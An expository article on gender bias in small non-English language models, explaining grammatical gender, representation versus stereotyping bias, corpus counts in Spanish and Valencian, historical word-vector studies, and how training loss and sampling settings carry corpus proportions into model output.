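# Gender bias in small, non-English language models and how training text reproduces stereotypes

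## Small language models, grammatical gender and two kinds of gender bias

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model's text treats women and men. The model may mention men several times as often as women, or it may make nurses women and engineers men when a story doesn't specify their gender. Language models learn such patterns from their training text. Most of the research concerns English, where gender shows mainly in pronouns such as *he* and *she*. Spanish, German and Czech also mark gender on nouns and adjectives, while Finnish has no grammatical gender, so findings about English may not hold for these languages. Small models for one or a few languages are useful for studying gender bias because their developers often document the training text, which lets other researchers compare it with what the model writes.

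### Predicting words

A language model is a program that calculates how probable text is. Given the words "The nurse picked up", it computes a probability for every possible next word, which is high for "the" and very low for "seventeen". It writes by selecting one of the more likely words, adding it to the end and repeating the calculation on the longer text. Engineers call this type of model decoder-only, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for European Languages* (2024) credits OpenAI's GPT-1 with pioneering the design.

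Other models are trained to fill gaps. Developers hide a word in a sentence, and the model computes probabilities for it from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Such models are mostly used to sort and label text. In "The ___ said she was tired", a gap-filling model can use the gender of "she" to predict the noun, while a next-word model has to produce the noun before the pronoun appears.

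In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common procedure, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens and rare strings split into many. In a German example from *LLäMmlein* (Pfister, Wunderle and Hotho, 2024), "Der Himmel ist blau" ("The sky is blue") has four words and four tokens, while the web address fragment "/de/c/trebic-unesco" counts as one word and eleven tokens. The paper's own 32,000-token vocabulary needs about 1.8 tokens per word on ordinary German web text.

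Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's probabilities. They start at random values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes a training corpus, a very large collection of text. At each position it computes probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. How the finished model uses words like "nurse" and "engineer" comes from billions of these small corrections and any later training, not from rules that someone wrote. Instruction tuning, a common later stage, uses example requests and answers to train the model to follow instructions.

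### Why developers build small models for single languages

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public administration, sets the limit at 20 billion parameters. The limit used here is about 15 billion, which includes the models that a university or a national library project can train or adapt.

One reason to build such models is that smaller languages make up very little of general text collections. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Finnish accounts for less than 1 percent of the text in Wikipedia and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The smallest multilingual models also have trouble staying in the user's language. When the *MÖVE* tests called for summaries in German, EuroLLM 1.7B, which was designed for European languages, produced German only 45.8 percent of the time, and Gemma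 2 2B did so 42.1 percent of the time. The problem seems to fade quickly with size, since Llama 3.1, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, reached at least 99 percent.

For research on bias, openness is a more important reason. Pfister and colleagues complain that the makers of models such as Mistral share little about their German training data. They published the corpus for their own models and logged the order in which the texts entered training, so researchers can look up what any saved intermediate version had been trained on.

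Small models lack some of the abilities of larger ones. On a benchmark of 29 German tasks, the German model with 1 billion parameters beat similarly sized multilingual models and did not differ significantly from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. But on a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge it scored 0.253, about the same as guessing among four answers. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly scored 0.40 or more.

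### Four model families

**LLäMmlein** is a family of German-only language models from the University of Würzburg. The first two versions have 120 million and 1 billion parameters, and a version with 7 billion followed. The training corpus is German web text from 2014 to 2023. Wikipedia is the largest single source, and news sites are also prominent. Training the 1-billion version took 64 graphics processors 32 days. The title of the university's announcement, *CAIDAS Trains First Purely German Large Language Model* (2024), is true only in a narrow sense, since a small German-only model in the style of GPT-2 already existed. Pfister and colleagues claim more carefully that theirs is the first German-only family with a fully documented training process. The University of Würzburg's *ground control to major llaemmlein* describes ModernGBERT, a sister family that the group trained to fill in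 missing words. *From Data to Device* (2026) presents ELMOD, a German-first model with 2.7 billion parameters for mobile devices.

**FinGPT** is a set of seven Finnish models, from 186 million to 13 billion parameters, that the University of Turku developed with the National Library of Finland and other partners. About 78 percent of the characters in its corpus come from three web crawls, and the rest includes news archives, e-books and the discussion forum Suomi24. The corpus has only 38 billion tokens, so the developers repeated it about eight times during training. The model with 8 billion parameters did better than the one with 13 billion, probably because of this repetition, and Luukkonen and colleagues estimate that about 10 billion parameters is the practical limit for a language with this much text. FinGPT is harder to audit than LLäMmlein because the developers cannot share the copyrighted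 part of the corpus.

**Aitana** is a model for Valencian, the form of Catalan spoken in the Valencian region of Spain. The GPLSI research group at the University of Alicante trained it from FLOR-6.3B, an existing model for Spanish and Catalan, by continuing the same word-prediction training on new text, a technique called continual pretraining. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of models for the languages of Spain and Latin America, lists 140 billion training tokens for FLOR-6.3B but only 2.6 billion for Aitana, which needed four graphics cards for 80 hours. According to GPLSI's *AITANA-6.3B*, three quarters of Aitana's tokens come from the regional government's official journal, and the rest from older issues of the same journal, parliamentary transcripts and a university bulletin. The group warns that the model tends to write in the same formal register. Aitana's 2026 successor, described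 in GPLSI's *Aitana-7B-S-base*, adds tourism texts and starts from a different model, Salamandra.

**Salamandra** is the broadest of the four. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained it from scratch on 35 European languages and computer code. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, of which only the first two count as small. The developers repeated the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque text to give these languages more weight, but English still makes up 42 percent of the words, against 17 percent for Spanish, 0.3 percent for Finnish and 0.2 percent for Basque. If a model like this shows a stereotype in Basque, it may well have learned it from text in another language.

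### How languages mark gender

Linguists commonly sort languages into three types. In a grammatical gender language, such as Spanish, German or Czech, every noun has a gender, and nouns for people usually show the gender of the person. A natural gender language, such as English or Swedish, has mostly neutral nouns (*neighbor*, *teacher*) and shows gender in pronouns. In a genderless language, such as Finnish or Turkish, neither nouns nor pronouns carry it. The same sentence looks like this in one language of each type:

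| Language | About a woman | About a man |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | La profesora está cansada porque durmió mal. | El profesor está cansado porque durmió mal. |
| English | The teacher is tired because she slept badly. | The teacher is tired because he slept badly. |
| Finnish | Opettaja on väsynyt, koska hän nukkui huonosti. | Opettaja on väsynyt, koska hän nukkui huonosti. |

Three Spanish words change with the teacher's gender: the article, the noun and the adjective. In English one pronoun changes. The Finnish sentence stays the same, because *hän* means both "he" and "she". A Finnish writer who wants to make the gender known has to use a first name, a word such as *nainen* ("woman"), or an addition such as "female teacher". Gender asymmetries are therefore much more visible in grammatical gender languages, as Sczesny and colleagues observe in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender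 Stereotyping and Discrimination?*

A model that writes from left to right settles the teacher's gender in the Spanish sentence as soon as it produces *La*, and the later words have to agree. In the English sentence, the gender is not settled until the sixth word. A Spanish model therefore has to pick a gender in many places where an English one can avoid doing so, and its training corpus contains far more gendered words to count.

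Grammatical gender, however, is only a rough guide to the gender of people. Spanish *mesa* ("table") is feminine and *despacho* ("desk") is masculine, though neither has anything to do with women or men. In *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, Gygax and colleagues point to nouns for people whose grammatical gender can differ from the person's. German *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is neuter, and a later pronoun may follow either the grammar (*es*, "it") or the person (*sie*, "she"). French *la personne* is feminine even when the person is a man. Masculine forms also often refer to mixed groups. Anyone who counts women and men in such a corpus has to separate words for people from words for things and decide how to handle the exceptions.

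Some languages also fall between the three types. *How to make a difference*, a study of how easily readers understand gender-fair German, mentions two mixed groups that Gygax and colleagues added. Norwegian and Dutch combine grammatical and natural gender, while Basque is genderless except for a few traces. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Bank estimate that 38 percent of people speak a language with grammatical gender. It also cites research finding that countries with such languages tend to have less gender equality. Because countries differ in many other respects, this correlation does not show that grammar causes the inequality.

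### Too few women, or women in the wrong roles

Derner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gender bias in text. Text shows representation bias when it mentions women and men out of proportion to their shares of the population. It shows stereotyping bias when it associates a gender with particular jobs, traits or roles.

Their example uses two tiny collections of text. The first mentions five male doctors and one female doctor. This is representation bias, but because everyone mentioned is a doctor, the text doesn't tie the profession to one gender more than the other. The second collection mentions five male doctors and five female nurses, which removes the representation bias but creates a complete stereotype, since all the men are doctors and all the women are nurses.

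A remedy for one problem may therefore leave the other unchanged. If a publisher added five hundred more female nurses and five hundred more male doctors to the second collection, the count would stay balanced and the stereotype would be as strong as before.

The two biases are harder to separate once a model trains on the text. Five of the six doctors in the first collection are men, so a model with no other information will favor "he" after "the doctor" by about five to one, and a user will reasonably see that as a stereotype about doctors. Derner and colleagues call the two biases orthogonal, meaning that either can occur without the other. This is true of texts, but they also cite a study that found a relation between the two in practice.

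Their definition of representation bias also reflects a choice to compare a text with the whole population, about half of which is female. If four in five speakers in a parliament were men, an accurate transcript of its debates would count as biased by this measure. That is defensible for studying what a model will learn from the transcript, but the figure alone is not evidence that whoever wrote the text treated women unfairly.

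### Portrayal and decisions

Either bias can, but does not always, cause harm, and researchers distinguish two kinds. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays people, for instance when its stories leave women out or show them only as nurses and mothers. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly, for instance when a program that ranks job applications puts women below equally qualified men. Despite its name, representational harm can come from stereotyping bias as well as from representation bias.

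Research on bias in non-English models has dealt almost entirely with how the models portray people. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models and found that all of them analyze only representational harm. The review attributes this to most of these languages lacking the labeled data needed to build systems that make predictions about people, which leaves few such systems to test. This reason is weaker now that an employer can ask a general chat model to rank job applications without any labeled data. FinGPT's developers warned against using their models for hiring decisions.

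Many studies do not specify which harm they address. Blodgett and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent, and that they gave little reasoning about why the behavior they studied would be harmful, and to whom. The measurements often fitted the stated motives poorly. About 21 percent of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, yet only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

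The criticism affects how a bias score should be interpreted. Suppose that a model portrays nine out of ten plumbers as men, and that nine out of ten plumbers in the country are men. In a tool that answers questions about the labor market, this is accurate. In one that writes schoolbooks, it may discourage girls from the trade, and in one that screens applicants for a plumbing job, it could keep a qualified woman from getting an interview. The score is the same in all three cases, so researchers cannot tell from it which of them to worry about.

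## Men and women in the training text

Who appears in a small model's training corpus depends largely on where its developers could find text. Developers of an English model can be selective, but those working on Finnish or Valencian need almost all the text they can get, and a single discussion forum or a government's official journal may supply a large part of it. The kind of text and its age affect how often women appear and in which roles.

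### Web crawls, official journals and old books

FinGPT's corpus is fairly representative of the text available in Finnish, a language with fewer than six million native speakers. Luukkonen and colleagues combined eleven sources and gave each a weight. Sources they considered open and of high quality received a weight of 3, which means their text appears three times in the corpus.

| Source | Share of characters | Share after weighting |
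|---|---|---|
| Three web crawls | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Discussion forums (Suomi24, Reddit) | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| E-books from the National Library | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| News archives and newspaper websites | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Out-of-copyright literature | 0.4% | 1.0% |

An automatic classifier labeled 31 to 42 percent of the text in each crawl as narrative, the largest category, and 7 to 15 percent as discussion. In two of the three crawls, it also labeled 3 to 4 percent as machine translation. Some of the Finnish web is therefore translated from other languages, and its descriptions of women and men come from the originals. The developers also ran a filter for obscenity and personal attacks, which removed 23 percent of the largest crawl and at most 5 percent of any other source. They exempted news, Wikipedia and the old books. Such a filter would miss most stereotypes because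 they can appear without obscenity or insults, as in a story where every nurse is a woman.

Aitana's corpus is much narrower. GPLSI collected roughly 1.3 billion Valencian tokens: 1.14 billion from old and new government documents, 138 million from parliamentary records and 29 million from the university bulletin. The corpus contains no novels, forums or newspapers. Text of this kind mostly mentions people in official roles, such as ministers, applicants for a post or speakers in a debate. Other text also shaped Aitana, because the model it started from, FLOR-6.3B, had already been trained on far more text of other kinds.

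Older writing enters such corpora partly because anyone may use and republish a novel without permission once its copyright has expired. FinGPT's out-of-copyright literature comes from Projekti Lönnrot, a digitization project, and consists of 2,574 works, mostly from before 1950. These works had a weight of 3, and training made about eight passes through the corpus, so the model processed each one about 24 times. Even so, they account for only 1 percent of the training text.

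Danish and Norwegian corpora contain old books as well. *Development and Evaluation of Pre-trained Language Models* (Al-Laith, Conroy and colleagues, 2024) describes the Danish Gigaword Corpus, which has about a billion words, including 25.6 million words of literature from 1700 to the present. The Norwegian Colossal Corpus has more than 7 billion words from various periods, some of them from books. Developers have trained general-purpose Scandinavian models on both corpora, and users of these models would have no particular reason to expect eighteenth-century prose in the training text.

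The amount of old text in the web crawls is harder to establish, because a crawl records when a page was downloaded, not when its text was written. Luukkonen and colleagues therefore give only download dates for their web sources. The 1 percent is a minimum, since websites also reproduce old novels, speeches and sayings.

### Counting references in Spanish and Valencian

In English, searching for *she* and *he* is nearly enough to get a rough count of the women and men in a text. Spanish sentences often omit the subject pronoun, and nouns for things also have grammatical gender, so Derner and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a large commercial model, to analyze the text one sentence at a time.

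Each request to the model contains five example sentences that the researchers analyzed by hand, followed by the new sentence and the instructions. The model must list every noun and pronoun except surnames, decide whether each one refers to a person, and record whether it is masculine or feminine. The researchers left out adjectives because an adjective takes its gender from a noun that is usually already counted. They then divided the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones.

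One of their five examples, from the debates of the European Parliament, begins "Mi colega Sr. Allan Hofmann se dirigió a los ciudadanos de Madrid" ("My colleague Mr. Allan Hofmann addressed the citizens of Madrid"). It continues "recordándoles que son personas con derechos y responsabilidades" ("reminding them that they are persons with rights and responsibilities"). The analysis looks like this:

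| Word | Person? | Grammatical gender | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| colega (colleague) | yes | masculine | one male reference |
| Sr. (Mr.) | yes | masculine | one male reference |
| Allan | yes | masculine | one male reference |
| ciudadanos (citizens) | yes | masculine | one male reference |
| Madrid | no | masculine | none |
| personas (persons) | yes | feminine | one female reference |
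| derechos (rights) | no | masculine | none |
| responsabilidades (responsibilities) | no | feminine | none |

The sentence adds four male references and one female reference, although it mentions one man and a crowd of both sexes. Allan Hofmann counts three times because the method counts words, not people. The citizens of Madrid count once as male, because *ciudadanos* is a masculine plural, and once as female, because *persona* is a feminine noun.

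To check the model's accuracy, the researchers labeled 100 Spanish and 100 Valencian sentences by hand. They counted a word as correct only if the model found it and assigned both labels correctly. The F-score combines precision, the share of the model's answers that were right, with recall, which falls with every word the model missed. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.24 percent in Spanish and 84.43 percent in Valencian. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the better of two freely available models in Spanish, reached 80.68 percent in that language. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters generally could not produce answers in the required format, so teams that build small models cannot yet use them to audit their own corpora this way.

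The scores are good, but they are weaker evidence about gender than they seem. In one sample of 1,000 European Parliament sentences, only 677 of 6,666 nouns and pronouns referred to people. If the test sentences were similar, the F-score mostly reflects how well the model handles words like *Madrid* and *derechos*. It does not show whether mistakes about people affect women and men equally. The Spanish test sentences also came from the same parliamentary debates as the five examples, so the test may have been easier than one on web text. Still, errors of this size could not produce the whole imbalance. If a tenth of the male references in that sample were really female, the ratio of male to female references would fall from 4:1 to about 2.6:1.

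Derner and colleagues drew two random samples of 1,000 sentences from each source. The Spanish text comes from four collections that researchers use to build translation systems, and the Valencian text comes from Aitana's training corpus.

| Source | Language | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament debates | Spanish | 3.98 : 1 | 3.94 : 1 |
| Web pages (CCAligned) | Spanish | 4.03 : 1 | 4.54 : 1 |
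| Global Voices articles | Spanish | 4.48 : 1 | 4.39 : 1 |
| News (WMT-News) | Spanish | 6.04 : 1 | 5.22 : 1 |
| University bulletin | Valencian | 2.21 : 1 | 2.88 : 1 |
| Official journal, old and new | Valencian | 2.72 : 1 | 2.41 : 1 |
| Parliamentary records | Valencian | 2.38 : 1 | 2.03 : 1 |

Every sample contains more male than female references, with ratios of roughly 4:1 to 6:1 in Spanish and 2:1 to 3:1 in Valencian. The samples are too small to rank the Valencian sources, since the two from the university bulletin differ from each other as much as the sources do. Derner and colleagues suggest that official Valencian documents may follow more inclusive writing conventions. If so, wording explains part of the difference from Spanish. The phrase *professors i professores* ("male and female teachers") adds one male and one female reference, which moves the ratio toward 1:1, but a bulletin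 that uses it is not about any more women than one that writes *professors*.

### What the ratios leave open

Derner and colleagues also report ratios for the English halves of the four translation collections. These range from 1.07:1 to 3.44:1, but they do not show that English text is fairer to women, because the English count used a different method. It searched for nine male words, such as *he*, *his* and *man*, and their nine female counterparts. In the first sample of parliamentary debates it found 32 male and 23 female words, while the Spanish method found 677 words for people in the translations of the same sentences. For example, *señor Presidente* adds two male references to the Spanish count, but "Mr President" adds none to the English one. The two versions mention the same people, so the gap between the English ratio of 1.4:1 and the Spanish ratio of 4:1 must come from the languages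 and the counting rules. The figures do not show how much each contributes, and Derner and colleagues offer the English ratios only as background.

Masculine plurals raise the Spanish ratios, because the method counts *los profesores* as male even when the group is mixed. Derner and colleagues defend this by saying that naming both genders has become the new standard in Spanish, and they cite guidelines from UN Women. That argument is about how people ought to write, so it does not show how many women a text is about. They also do not report how many of the masculine words are plurals for mixed groups. If half of the 541 male references in the first parliamentary sample were such plurals, excluding them would halve the ratio to 2:1.

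Epicene words, which have a fixed grammatical gender whoever they refer to, have the opposite effect. They make up only 5.8 percent of the references to people in the eight Spanish samples, but 258 of them were counted as female and only 92 as male. Almost a quarter of the 1,078 female references are therefore words such as *personas* ("people"), *gente* ("people") and *víctima* ("victim"), which don't indicate anyone's gender. Without the epicene words, the combined ratio of male to female references would rise from 4.6:1 to 5.9:1.

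Whether these conventions are faults depends on what the count is for. A language model learns which word forms follow which others, and for that purpose a masculine plural counts as a masculine form, whoever it refers to. The ratios are therefore a better guide to what a model will write than to how many women and men the text describes. In a retraining experiment by the same researchers, models wrote about more men after further training on stories about men, which supports this reading.

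The method does not work for Finnish, which has no grammatical gender. A count for FinGPT's corpus would have to rely on first names and the few words that show gender, and its result, like the English one, would not be comparable with the Spanish ratios.

### Gender associations decade by decade

A ratio measures how often a corpus refers to women and men, but not what they are associated with in the text. Researchers commonly use word vectors to study associations in old text. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program computes from the words that appear around a given word. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers, so the distance between two vectors is a rough measure of how differently people used the two words.

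Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, applied this to American English. They took existing sets of vectors, each computed from the books and other texts of a single decade of the twentieth century. For each decade they averaged the vectors of male words such as *he* and *him* into one vector, m, and those of female words into another, f. The gender score of a job title or adjective with vector w is then

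bias(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference between two vectors. The score is positive if the word is closer to the female words and negative if it is closer to the male ones.

The researchers compared the scores for jobs with census data. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, jobs with more women scored closer to the female words. The relation stayed stable, so a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 percent female, whatever the decade. The average score for jobs was negative throughout, but it moved toward zero between the 1950s and the 1990s as more women entered these jobs.

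A further test on modern news text makes it less likely that text simply mirrors the labor market. Garg and colleagues had ratings from American internet users of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. When they used the ratings and the census figures together to predict the vector scores, only the ratings made a significant difference, so the text was closer to what people believed about jobs than to who actually did them.

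The adjectives closest to women also changed, from words like *charming*, *placid* and *delicate* in 1910 to words like *maternal*, *caring* and *emotional* in 1990. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. Words for intelligence moved closer to women, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. Garg and colleagues warn that rankings of single words are noisy, and that books from 1910 may not represent what most people thought at the time.

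There is less evidence for languages other than English, and it is less clear-cut. In *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990*, Wevers (2019) computed separate word vectors for each of six national newspapers in each of four decades. He built the male and female vectors from words such as *vader* ("father") and *moeder* ("mother") and from popular first names. He then compared them with the vectors for about 12,500 job titles and for lists of words about emotions, money, sexuality and other themes. For each theme, he fitted a straight line through the four decades to see whether it had moved towards men or women.

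Across the six newspapers combined, most shifts were small. Job titles began closer to men and moved only slightly toward women, although women's share of employment rose from 27.5 percent in 1950 to almost 35 percent in 1990. Words about working in general moved slightly toward men. Two themes changed most clearly, each shifting in the same direction in every newspaper. Words about money began closer to women and moved toward men, while words about sexuality began closer to men and moved toward women.

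The newspapers also moved in different directions, which partly explains the small averages. In the liberal or conservative *Telegraaf*, *NRC Handelsblad* and *Parool*, at least 80 percent of the shifts went toward men. In the social-democratic *Vrije Volk* and the Protestant *Trouw*, 72 percent went toward women. The Catholic *Volkskrant* was the most stable, with no clear change in more than half of its themes. A developer who adds a newspaper archive to a training corpus therefore cannot assume that later volumes are less stereotyped than earlier ones, and the choice of newspaper may matter as much as the decade.

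Wevers's measure leaves out words that do not appear in a Dutch dictionary, a filter he used because the scanned text contained recognition errors. He also notes that word vectors do not capture what a newspaper expresses through grammar, for instance by writing about women mainly in passive sentences.

A German corpus covers a much longer period, but its creators have used it to study other prejudices. For *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings*, Walter, Kirschner and colleagues (2021) collected the debates of the Reichstag and the Bundestag from 1867 to 2020, about 380 million tokens, and divided them into nine political periods. They measured antisemitism by comparing how closely Christian and Jewish terms were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, and with religious, economic and patriotic vocabulary. Antisemitic associations increased toward the Nazi period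 and peaked in the Weimar Republic, as historians would expect. The same procedure would work for gender with different word lists, though Walter and colleagues did not try it. They do report that *Herr* ("Mr." or "gentleman") is prominent in the debates, and a sample speech they print from 1914 opens with "Meine Herren" ("Gentlemen").

The German study also has only 230,000 tokens from the Nazi period, when the Reichstag hardly met, compared with 77 million for 1890 to 1918. In a sample of scanned lines from before 1945, 23 percent contained at least one recognition error. Some words also went out of use or changed their meaning, so Walter and colleagues had to adjust their word lists for the years after 1949. Anyone measuring gender bias over 150 years would have the same problem, because job titles also come into use and fall out of it.

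### Models trained only on dated text

Some researchers train whole language models on the writing of a single period because modern models imitate older writing poorly. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o, a large commercial model, to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They had trained a second program to estimate when a text was written, and it tended to date the results to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one did not help.

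Underwood and colleagues' alternative, GPT-1914, is an English model with 774 million parameters. Training it on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914 cost an estimated $1,440. The dating program placed the model's continuations in the early twentieth century, with nearly the same spread of dates as the real books. Its prose is less coherent than GPT-4o's. Underwood and colleagues tested style and plausibility, not gender, but one of the questions behind their work is whether "New Woman" novels changed attitudes to marriage. They suggest comparing models trained with and without such novels.

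*TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes another English model, TimeCapsule, which has 1.2 billion parameters. It was trained on mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875, and 37 percent of them are parliamentary and legal texts. Grigorian and Yaghoobian counted 218 million uses of *he*, *him* and *his* and 43.7 million of *she* and *her*, a ratio of 4.99:1. Derner and colleagues used a similar word search on modern English and never found a ratio above 3.44:1, so the 19th-century corpus seems more male. The 4.99:1 ratio should not be compared with the Spanish ratios, which happen to be about the same size.

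The figure describes TimeCapsule's corpus, not its output. Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that the model preserves Victorian assumptions about both gender and empire, but the associations they tested in the finished model concern other subjects. In TimeCapsule, for example, "progress" is close to "dominion" and "conquest", while in a modern model it is close to "improvement" and "invention". It is not known whether the model's stories also contain five men for every woman.

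Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters. According to a summary on daily.dev, they trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher could ask these models the same question about women's work and compare the answers from before and after each world war. The summary does not give the models' language or any results on gender. Talkie, one of the largest models of this type, has 13 billion parameters and, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several others with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930.

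Smaller languages rarely have enough old text for this. Al-Laith and colleagues trained two gap-filling models from scratch on 839 Danish and Norwegian novels from 1870 to 1900, about 53 million words. They also continued the training of an existing Danish model on the same novels. The models were then tested on classifying sentences from the novels as positive, negative or neutral. The continued model scored 0.77, while the two trained only on the novels scored 0.56 and 0.59. However, the continued model had also learned from modern Danish, which makes it less suitable as evidence about the nineteenth century. None of these tests concerned gender.

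An experiment in English shows that continued training on text from one period can shift a model's gender associations. In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues continued the training of four small models, including BERT and GPT-2, on 30.6 million words of American text from the 1990s. They compared the models' associations with a 1990 survey of which adjectives people considered masculine or feminine, and with census data on jobs. BERT improved the most, and its associations ended up closer to these records than those of word vectors. But this continued training used only text from the 1990s and allowed up to 300 passes through it, so old novels that make up 1 percent of a mixed corpus, as in FinGPT, may have a much weaker effect.

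### Preserving historical bias

Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately left the imbalance of nearly five to one in their corpus, on a principle they call "archival honesty". Men dominated authorship, politics and science in the period, and the pronoun count reflects this. If they had added women until the numbers were even, the model would have described a society that did not exist and hidden the inequality that a historian might want to study. They make the same argument about later training that teaches a model to avoid offensive statements. A Victorian model that cannot connect progress with empire may be more pleasant to talk to, but it is of little use for studying how Victorians justified empire.

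This is convincing for a research tool, with one reservation. The corpus accurately reflects what libraries kept and scanned, but not Victorian life as a whole. Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that it underrepresents working-class and colonized people and anything passed on by word of mouth. Its pronoun counts also don't reflect the fact that women were about half of the population in 1850. Historians can allow for these gaps because they know the dates and sources of the text.

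Grigorian and Yaghoobian distinguish specialized historical models from general-purpose ones and do not recommend the historical models for wide use as chatbots. A historian treats the model's output as evidence about the corpus, but someone who asks an assistant for a job advertisement or a bedtime story wants to use the text. Nothing in that text indicates that a phrase about women was influenced by a novel from 1890.

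The corpus of a general-purpose model is not a record of any particular time, so the argument from honesty also lacks the record it requires. FinGPT's developers mixed novels from before 1950 with forum posts from 2020, removed almost a quarter of one web crawl, and included each old book three times because they valued well-edited prose. These decisions were sensible, but they changed the proportions of women and men in the corpus before anyone proposed correcting those proportions.

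## How training turns word counts into predictions

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve a measure of how well its probabilities fit the text. This moves the probabilities toward the proportions in the corpus, including the proportions of mentions of women and men.

### The training loss

The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

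where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ adds up the results for all positions. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes the parameters so that the average falls.

Suppose a corpus contains the words "The engineer said that" 100 times, followed by "he" 80 times and by "she" 20 times. If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the remainder, its average loss at this position is

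L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

| Probability of "he" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 |

The slope of this curve is −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which equals zero at p = 0.8, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportion in the text. The loss is higher if the model gives "he" and "she" equal probability, or if it exaggerates the imbalance in the text. If the model gave "she" zero probability, the loss would be infinite.

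This calculation describes an ideal case in which training can set the probability for this phrase without affecting any other. In a real model, the same parameters also affect predictions in other sentences, such as those about mechanics or nurses, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the probability may end up above or below 0.8. All 80 uses of "he" count equally, whether they refer to actual men or are masculine generics (masculine forms for mixed groups or people of unknown gender).

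### From probabilities to words

A program can exaggerate a difference that training only copied from the text, depending on how it picks words from these probabilities. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "he" for all 100 engineers.

Most chat programs draw words at random according to their probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "he" for an engineer stays at 80 percent. At 0.5, the program squares both probabilities, which gives 0.64 and 0.04. Rescaling then raises the probability of "he" to 0.64/0.68, or about 94 percent. At 0.7 it is about 88 percent. Low temperatures are popular because they keep out unlikely words that would make the text incoherent.

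Other methods discard unlikely words. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example it keeps both pronouns, but if "he" had a probability of 0.92, "she" would never appear.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a real model, the English-language OLMo 7B, whose developers published its entire training corpus. The model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" for 220 occupations, under four sampling settings, including temperatures of 1 and 0.7. The sampling setting and the type of opening explained less than 3 percent of the variation in how often the texts were about women.

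This result shows that occupation matters far more than temperature within the usual range of settings. It is only weak evidence against the arithmetic, because the test did not include a temperature of 0.5 or a program that always picks the most likely word. Lower temperatures also push mostly female jobs toward women, which partly cancels the opposite shift in mostly male jobs when results are averaged over all jobs. *Gender representation in large language models* (2026), a comparison of several languages, likewise attributes gender associations to the models' parameters rather than to sampling. This fits the arithmetic, since two equally likely pronouns remain equally likely at any temperature.

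### Comparing a model's output with its own corpus

If the loss argument is right, a model's output should follow the counts in its training text. Few researchers can check this, because most developers do not release their corpora. Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents per occupation from OLMo's training text and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. *Homemaker* had the highest share of female words, at 84.8 percent.

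The texts OLMo wrote correlated strongly with these counts but were more lopsided. Thaler and colleagues measured how far the average occupation was from an even split between the genders, and found a distance of 25 percentage points in the corpus and 35 in the output. The cause of the increase is uncertain. Some of it may come from the sampling settings, since three of the four favor likely words, and some from the counting. A sentence such as "The nurse told him to wait" adds a male word to the corpus count for nurses, while the researchers discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words. The corpus figures therefore blur the differences between jobs more than the output figures do.

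The correlation was much weaker in two instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, which generated text about women more often. Experiments that change the training text and retrain the model are better evidence of cause than this correlation.

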